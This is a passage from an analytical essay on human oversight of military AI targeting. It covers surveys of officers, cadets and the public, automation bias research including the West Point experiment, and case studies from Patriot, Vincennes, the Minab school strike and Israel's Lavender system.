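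Lushenko replies that senior officers probably judge AI in similar ways at every level of command, since their job is to connect battles with campaigns and strategy. This is possible, but his survey did not test it. He says that a study of senior British officers supports his view. In *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) asked serving military personnel about human augmentation, meaning technologies that raise physical or mental performance above the normal human range. Nine focus groups and 43 survey respondents discussed ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and accountability. Some of these principles also apply to AI, but a soldier's view of a drug that keeps him awake is weak evidence of whether he would let software choose a plan.

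Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it will probably perform as expected. The generals' objections go beyond performance. Rainey could expect a program to choose good plans and still think that a commander should choose, and Bradley's point about accountability would apply to a drone that never missed. An officer with these views might rate an autonomous system at 4 for trust and still oppose its use. A rating also does not show what an officer would do when given a machine's advice, which a separate experiment measured in West Point cadets.

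The survey provides its best evidence on which weapons officers prefer. Its results are consistent with the generals' view of the use of force, but they provide little evidence about the generals' view that AI should draft plans and people should choose among them.

### Cadets in America and Australia

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. This was a new group, so the results count as separate evidence. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission.

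If the cadets keep these views, the generals of the 2050s may be more relaxed about autonomy than Bradley is. But research that Lushenko cites suggests that high initial trust in AI declines as people see it make mistakes, and few cadets have seen a system fail when it mattered. Researchers would have to survey the same people again in ten or twenty years to learn whether the cadets belong to a more trusting generation or are simply young.

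Australian cadets gave a more cautious answer a few years earlier. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reports on research by Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt of the Australian Defence Force Academy, who asked 800 trainee officers whether they would deploy in a team that included robots. Most were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" when the robots had the most ability to think and act on their own. Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* dates their survey of the academy's cadets to 2019.

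*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, probably draws on the same data. It describes the academy's cadets as open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". The two descriptions are compatible, because a cadet may welcome a robot that carries supplies but refuse to patrol beside one that decides for itself when to shoot.

The American cadets may have seemed bolder than the Australians because the surveys asked different questions. The Australian cadets were asked about deploying with the machine, so they had to imagine what it might do to them, while the Americans only had to rate their trust in it. AI also advanced in the four years between the surveys, and the Australian results are now mainly of historical interest.

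### Finnish officers and the neighbour to the east

Finnish officers offer a useful check because their country borders Russia. Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 134 students on the Finnish general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025, 69 percent of those invited. Most had served for ten to fifteen years, so they were younger than the American war college students but far more experienced than cadets.

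The Finnish officers said how far they agreed with fixed statements, rather than rating random combinations, and about two-thirds explained their answers in their own words. The researchers told them to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so any remaining objections had to rest on other grounds.

One statement was that advanced AI could independently run precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers objected that decisions about human lives must stay with people, because a human has to answer for them. They were happy for AI to help with planning, model options and risks, and build a picture of the situation. Their reasons are very close to Rainey's and Bradley's.

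Some officers made exceptions that the American generals have not discussed much. One suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Another was that a machine could issue an order as well as a human if the order is necessary and there is practically only one thing to do. For example, it could tell people in a command post to take cover when a missile is about to hit. But it is hard to tell when there really is only one option, since a program that has missed the others will also report only one.

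The Finnish officers also responded to a second statement, about whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, a shared and constantly updated display of where all the forces are. Many said they could if the system had been tested enough, had proved itself in practice and worked in a way they understood. Some thought an AI-generated picture would often be better than a human one, but they still wanted a person to help interpret it. Such a display is closer to the software that commanders actually use than Lushenko's experiment was, and the responses suggest that officers set conditions for trusting even an information system.

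Turunen and Keinonen conclude that Finnish officers strongly support AI in demanding military tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop". In several written answers, officers went further and said that humans should always have the last word, which would put a person "in the loop".

Officers also gave their views on limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Many thought this would mean deliberately weakening their own forces. Opposition to such a limit grew markedly in autumn 2025, when most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would only give the adversary an advantage.

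This shift is compatible with the generals' position, since Rainey would also reject restricting AI to routine work. An officer can oppose that limit and still insist on making the final decision. The shift shows that these officers wanted more from AI, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they were ready to give up control.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. AI improved a lot between 2023 and 2025, and the officers had watched two more years of war in Ukraine. But the autumn 2025 answers probably came from a new class of students, who may have differed from earlier classes in other ways. Each round was also fairly small, since the 134 people were spread over several rounds.

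The Finnish officers said they accepted AI mainly because Finland has to keep up with technology and because Russia uses it. In the American experiment, adoption by a rival had no effect on trust, but those officers were judging whether a system would work, while the Finns were judging whether their country should use it. Turunen and Keinonen go further and write that a small nation plainly cannot insist on moral superiority if it gives the enemy a significant advantage. That is their own judgement, which a survey of officers could not establish.

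### The public in nine countries

Civilians draw some of the same distinctions as officers. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images for supply routes to using a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

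People in all nine countries rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it scored 3.89 out of 7. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The system in the question was defensive, and an autonomous weapon built for attack would probably have scored lower. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the war college students, because asking whether a system is appropriate is different from asking whether it is trustworthy.

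Support depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society. Those who favoured a strong military and the use of force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to people's views of the six uses taken together, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see AI as a dangerous technology that their country must not leave to its rivals. The Finnish officers made much the same argument.

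Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, so two Germans chosen at random are likely to disagree about military AI nearly as much as a German and an American. Overall support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, and the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller.

Of the lethal uses, respondents most readily accepted software that identifies possible targets for later air strikes. Cooper's promise that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot rules out the use the public likes least. He can still use AI for nearly everything else, and most respondents would not object.

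## How well people judge a machine's advice

Cooper, Rainey and Bradley all want a person to make the final decision, but this helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad. If the duty officer approves a strike on every vehicle that the software labels a probable missile launcher, his strikes will be as accurate as the software. His approval will only delay each strike slightly and let investigators identify who approved it.

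Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the duty officer approves a strike on a timber lorry because the machine mislabelled it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a real launcher crosses the video in plain view but the officer doesn't look because no alert appears. Errors of omission are harder to investigate afterwards because nobody had to approve anything.

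Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is known to be more reliable than the alternative. Troops in Somalia disconnected Maven's early software, but more than half of its detections were wrong, so this was not necessarily algorithm aversion. It would have been if the software had proved more reliable than their own eyes. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* adds that distrust wastes public money, because the army has paid for a system that nobody uses.

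### Why better software can hide its mistakes

Automation bias may not decrease as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Lack of practice is one likely reason people miss a larger share of a machine's mistakes when mistakes are rare. If an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day and 5 percent are wrong, he sees two or three mistakes daily and learns what they look like. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, he sees a mistake about every 20 days, and the checks in between will have felt like wasted time. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

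Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give an example from driving. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot software. He knew he was supposed to watch the road, but by his own account he became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

Unreliable machines can also make their operators less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that kept halting with badly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

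### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a test that measured what people do with advice, whereas Lushenko's survey had asked officers how far they would trust a machine. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of these features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

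Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all university-educated and aged 25 or younger. They were among the 9,000 people in nine countries who took the same test in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

| Share who changed their answer | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| After any advice | 6.5 percent | 11.6 percent |
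| After advice from an algorithm | 6.5 percent | 12.1 percent |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1 percent | 11.1 percent |
| When the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5 percent | 11.7 percent |
| When the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6 percent | 11.4 percent |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

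Both groups followed the human analyst almost as often as the algorithm, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows how readily the participants took advice, with little sign that they deferred to machines in particular.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the public. Commanders would want officers to respond as the cadets did, but only if the description is true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on the description. An officer who believes a vendor's exaggerated test results could be worse off than one who ignores them.

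To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9 percent. These counts seem to include the trials in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. A second analysis covered only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. It put the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The estimated effect of being a cadet was −0.937 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about two-fifths of a comparable civilian's:

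e^(−0.937) ≈ 0.39

The result for algorithm aversion is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept his own would seem to count as having rejected good advice. The paper describes a filter that should have excluded such cases, but it seems not to have done so. An algorithm that is right half the time will differ from a cadet's first answer in about half the trials, whatever the cadet's skill. That would be about 260 trials, but the percentages are based on 516, which is close to the total number of easier trials in which cadets received advice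 from an algorithm. The true rate of aversion could be much lower than 44 percent, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

### Were the cadets better trained or better at the task?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions in war may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives this explanation little support, because people's background in AI made no measurable difference to how often they followed wrong advice.

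The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In the untimed practice rounds, where each question had two possible answers, they got 77 percent right and the public got 52 percent, so many of the public were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested algorithm, and it seems harsh to call this bias. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

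The groups differed in other ways too. About 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public, and more of them studied science or engineering. The cadets came from one American academy and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. Experience with chatbots could affect how people treat an algorithm's advice, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology.

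It is harder to generalize from these cadets to a commander. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, who earned a tiny amount of course credit for a test that took about 12 minutes, and nobody would die if they chose wrongly. A general who reviews a strike often cannot check the picture herself, but the analysis of errors left out the harder rounds, in which the cadets could not check either. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

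Two features of the test probably made good judgment easier than it is in a headquarters. The cadets chose an answer before they heard the advice, whereas the duty officer usually sees the label and the picture together. The advice was also wrong half the time, so the cadets never had the long run of correct advice that made people careless in Lyell and Coiera's review. The experiment shows that cadets don't automatically defer to an algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence of how an officer would treat software that has been right 400 times in a row.

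### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and killed three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita summarise a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board found a series of human and machine failures and criticised the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy as badly suited to the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. Its 2002 manual made that mode the default and warned that an incoming ballistic missile would leave crews very little time to decide. That default makes sense against ballistic missiles, but friendly aircraft were also flying over Iraq.

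Having a person in the loop did not prevent these mistakes. In some of the incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack on an aircraft the system had misidentified. Crews had trained with rote drills and knew of Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

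### What Aegis knew about Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification. The claim also appears in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which cites a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*.

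According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane accurately and recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet. It also recorded a transponder code in a mode that airliners use, but a military attacker could have used the same mode as a disguise. These data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the plane was one. People had to identify the type of aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could do so.

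The crew decided that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, largely because of one stray reading. The sailor responsible for identification queried the plane's transponder with a separate device and briefly saw a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had to adjust the device by hand to follow the plane. He had set it to the distance of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which both civilian and military aircraft used, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded that code from Flight 655. But the sailor announced an F-14, and another crew member added the mistaken label to the large display in front of the captain, where it appeared in the same format as the radar's data.

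The crew made its second mistake less than a minute before the captain fired. A sailor began to report that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the same information on his console but passed the report on without looking. He had worked with these sailors and believed they were reliable, and he later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching the gunboats on the large display, which could not show altitude, so he would not have noticed the contradiction.

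The investigators suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit that expectation. A few people resisted it. One officer on the Vincennes told the captain that the plane might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the plane was no threat, but he was not in a gun battle and the plane was not flying towards his ship.

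Senior U.S. commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The head of Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that one more piece of information would have been decisive when the captain had so little time. The chairman had an interest in the answer, because he also cleared the captain of blame and held Iran principally responsible. But he was right that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked.

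Algorithm aversion doesn't describe either mistake well. The adviser had no objection to the machine's data but never looked at it. The sailor who identified the F-14 gave too much weight to a single instrument reading, which is closer to automation bias. Telling this crew to trust its equipment more might have corrected the altitude error but made the F-14 label even more convincing. In the Patriot case, the system made the wrong identification and an operator confirmed it, so more doubt would have helped. Orders to trust machines more, or less, are too general to prevent both accidents.

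### How many errors get through

Suppose software gives the air base's headquarters 2,000 recommendations during a campaign and 5 percent of them are wrong. Officers review every one and catch 60 percent of the errors. They stop 60 bad recommendations and approve 40:

2,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 40

The headquarters could truthfully report that a person had approved every action. How much protection that gives depends on the catch rate:

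| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors stopped | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 100 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 70 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 40 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 20 |
| 95 percent | 95 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, and real figures for how often military staffs catch a machine's mistakes are not public. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in tests of people working with AI, including in healthcare, experts often struggle to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

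More accurate software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if it makes people careless, but the improvement has to be large. In the same example, suppose a new version is wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the officers trust it so much that they catch none of its errors. Twenty errors get through, half as many as before. If the new version is wrong 3 percent of the time, it makes 60 errors, and the headquarters does worse than before if the officers catch fewer than a third of them. A commander also cares about which errors remain, because one strike on a school may matter more to her than all the wasted missiles that the new version prevents.

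Reviewers can also reject good advice. If they turn down 10 percent of the 1,900 correct recommendations, they lose 190 good ones to stop 60 bad ones. About three-quarters of their rejections are then mistakes, although a high number of rejections might look like careful supervision. Whether stopping the bad advice is worth losing the good depends on the recommendation. Delaying a truck for an hour usually does little harm, but refusing to intercept a real missile could kill people on the base.

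A second reviewer who also catches 60 percent of errors would reduce the remaining 40 to 16 if he examines each case afresh. He will catch far fewer if he sees that a colleague has approved the case and assumes the colleague was careful. On the Vincennes, the adviser passed the report of a descending plane to the captain, and neither checked it.

### What commanders could do about it

CSET advises commanders to train operators in what the software can and cannot do, and to make those involved in lethal operations pass an exam. This would have addressed part of the Patriot problem, but the content of the training also matters. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little background relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those with the most background. A one-day introduction might therefore move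 some officers from too little trust to too much. The West Point results did not show this pattern, so the risk is uncertain, but it would be easy to test officers before and after a course.

Operators should probably spend much of their training on examples of the software's mistakes, since they will rarely see any during normal work if the software is good. They also need to practise without it, because an officer who has not identified a vehicle unaided for a year is in a weak position to overrule a classifier. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, critics worried that automation had left pilots with too little experience of difficult flying.

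A headquarters could estimate its own catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. It would need many of them. If reviewers caught 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, and about 20 to 60 errors could get through in the example. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may also look harder than usual. The measured rate would still be more useful than a certificate that everyone had completed the course. CSET recommends certifying units regularly, and that certification could include a measured catch rate.

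CSET also recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system, and change its settings as conditions change. A Patriot commander could allow automatic fire during a ballistic missile attack and require manual identification when friendly aircraft are overhead. Such limits don't depend on a tired operator noticing an error, but someone must still notice when conditions change. Both conditions may also occur at once, if an enemy fires missiles while friendly aircraft are overhead.

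Changing the procedure or the screen may be easier than either. The duty officer could record his own judgment of the video before the software's label appears, as the cadets did. This would take several seconds per vehicle, and staff at a headquarters trying to approve strikes faster will be tempted to drop it. After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. One word there would have contradicted the false reports while the captain was deciding.

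CSET's last recommendation is to record the software's flaws and users' mistakes, and to make one officer in each unit responsible for this. These records can reveal patterns that no single operator would see, such as a classifier that keeps mistaking cranes for launchers. But reviewers will mostly record the errors they caught. In the example, the log would contain the 60 bad recommendations they stopped and perhaps none of the 40 they approved, unless someone checked after each strike whether the software's prediction matched what was there.

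Superiors also have to believe the reports. The UK Post Office used faulty accounting software and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the Post Office had substantial evidence of errors in the system, yet preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. A sergeant who reports that the targeting software is wrong needs some assurance that his commander will check the software before questioning his competence.

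## What happens to human approval when targeting speeds up

An officer who knows how the software tends to fail still needs time to look for its mistakes. A headquarters can use the time AI saves to examine each target longer or to attack more targets. If it attacks more, the officers who approve strikes may have less time for each one than they had before the software. Admiral Cooper promised both speed and human decisions during the war with Iran, so that campaign is a good case for studying what happened to approvals.

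### One target every 2.9 minutes

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that AI had helped American forces "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration is authentic. On average, then, the force hit a new target every 2.9 minutes:

96 × 60 / 2,000 = 2.88 minutes

If one officer had approved every strike, working around the clock, he would have had 2.9 minutes for each. Ten officers sharing the work and keeping the same hours could have spent 29 minutes on each strike, and fifty could have spent about 2.4 hours. The Pentagon has not published the number of approvers.

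The average also hides a much faster start. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and more than 11,000 by 28 March, according to U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, gives a figure for an earlier war, in which an American-led coalition fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria:

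| Period | Targets hit | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| Iran, first 96 hours | about 2,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| Iran, first 29 days | more than 11,000 | 3.8 minutes |
| Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 88 minutes |

AI probably accounts for only part of the thirtyfold difference between the second row and the last. Iran had naval bases, missile sites and headquarters that planners could list years in advance, while Islamic State had few fixed bases and its fighters hid among civilians.

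Stanley also had a reason to credit the software generously. He made his declaration in a pollution case in which the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sought to shut down the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Elon Musk's company xAI. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports his view that stopping the turbines would put national security at risk. The Justice Department's motion, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, attributes the 2,000 targets to the military version of xAI's Grok model. According to the website Spill, the declaration itself credits "MSS workflows", meaning routines inside the Maven Smart System, of which Grok is one component. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that sources told CNN a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude,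 had sifted data to flag potential targets.

Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets is probably right, because Cooper gave nearly the same one in early March. Israel National News reported him saying that his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours. But he was counting everything that American forces had hit, so Stanley's figure seems to cover the whole campaign in its first four days. Nobody has estimated how many of those targets the force would have hit without AI.

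The interval between strikes also doesn't measure how long anyone thought about them. A car factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day or more to build. Many of the Iranian sites were deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has built over decades and that military lawyers can examine, with another human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Eight or nine people working ordinary hours for a month could spend 40 minutes on each of 2,000 targets. A crew that fired a missile every three minutes would then have been carrying out decisions that other people had made slowly.

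The public accounts only partly support this favourable reading. After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The time available also depends on the step with the fewest people. If a headquarters has thirty analysts and one lawyer on duty, the lawyer will have very little time even when the analysts have plenty.

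### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By early March, a preliminary American review had found that the United States was probably responsible, but the government has still not said so publicly. The full investigation has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to withhold it until after the elections. Outsiders know about the investigation from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times carried.

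The error was years old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite pictures that the Washington Post analysed, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances soon afterwards. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system with no link to the main target database, which went on listing the school as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

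In February 2026 staff loaded the site into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staffs had spent hours preparing such lists, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

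Several officials have described Maven's place in the process, and people who have seen an unreleased investigation allege overreliance on it. Nobody has produced evidence that an algorithm chose the school on its own. The headline of NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* goes further than the officials did. It is also unknown whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list, whether a language model ever processed its file, and whether anyone would have ordered a new picture if they had trusted the software less. If staff skipped a check because they assumed Maven had done it, they made an error of omission caused by automation bias.

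Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blame human analysts for missing either the changes in the imagery or public information about the school. An internet search might have been enough to save the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. His article adds that AI "would not be likely to make" such an error. That is too generous, because AI could have caught the mistake only if someone had directed it to the right evidence. According to the same article, software that compares old and new satellite pictures examined a fixed target only if a human reviewer had first noticed something odd, and a language model that read the database entry would have seen the site listed as a naval facility.

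The usual explanation, outdated imagery, may be incomplete. According to NDTV and The Decoder, the New York Times found that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite pictures. Pictures from 2019 should have shown the wall, and an image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Either the staff's pictures were older or less sharp than that, or somebody mistook a school for a naval building because it was labelled as one. A newer image would have fixed the problem of old or unclear pictures, but it might not have stopped somebody from trusting the label.

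More time for the final approval would not necessarily have helped either. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Each of them could have worked carefully and still checked the same wrong database entry. An officer with an hour instead of three minutes does better only if he uses it to get information from outside the database.

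The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams map who lives and works around a target and look for less risky ways to strike it. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. A review was not required, and officials do not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school. But the cuts removed one of the few steps at which someone would have started by looking at the site's surroundings rather than its label.

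The hurry was also a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's top lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from reacting quickly to an attack. Unlike a missile launcher, which may drive off within the hour, a building will still be there next week. The best argument for the hurry is that the opening strikes were meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which requires hitting many sites almost at once. That explains why the first day's target list was long, but not why a doubtful building had to stay on it.

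United Nations investigators were harsher in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike that day. They said that its failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. The report faults the United States for failing in its duty to check, which American commanders had whether or not they used AI.

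### Lavender and the Gospel

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza give much more detail about how long officers looked at a machine's suggestions, but the Israeli army disputes them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets.

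The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

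If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that the target is male would catch very few of the errors that matter, because a policeman or a man who shares a fighter's name would pass.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a program that combines sources into a score could fit either description. The review times the officers described are harder to reconcile with the army's account, though both could be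 partly true if the rules required a proper examination and some units stopped doing it under pressure. Six anonymous officers cannot establish what a whole army did, and the army has not published records of review times that would settle the question.

The Gospel's speed is less controversial, because Israeli officers have boasted of it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. His figures do not include how long people spent checking those targets.

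People set the limits in all of these accounts. According to Abraham's sources, the army decided that 10 percent was an acceptable error rate and chose the score above which a person counted as a militant. They also said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The army said it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each target. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after that attack but said its forces followed the law. If the officers' account is right, people made the most important judgments about Lavender before anyone saw a name, and the officer with 20 seconds could do little to change their effect.

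### When the options are already fixed

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think this is a general problem with promises about the final decision. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they call the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person is asked for approval, the software may already have determined where to put forces and which targets come first, so the person chooses only among the remaining options.

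Suppose software has a list of 400 sites that might support the launchers near the air base. It drops those it scores as unlikely, ranks the rest and sends 40 to the duty officer, who studies each one carefully and rejects four. In effect, the software has decided about the other 360, which he never sees. One of those may be an isolated fuel store, where a strike would have stopped the launchers just as well as a strike on a depot in a village.

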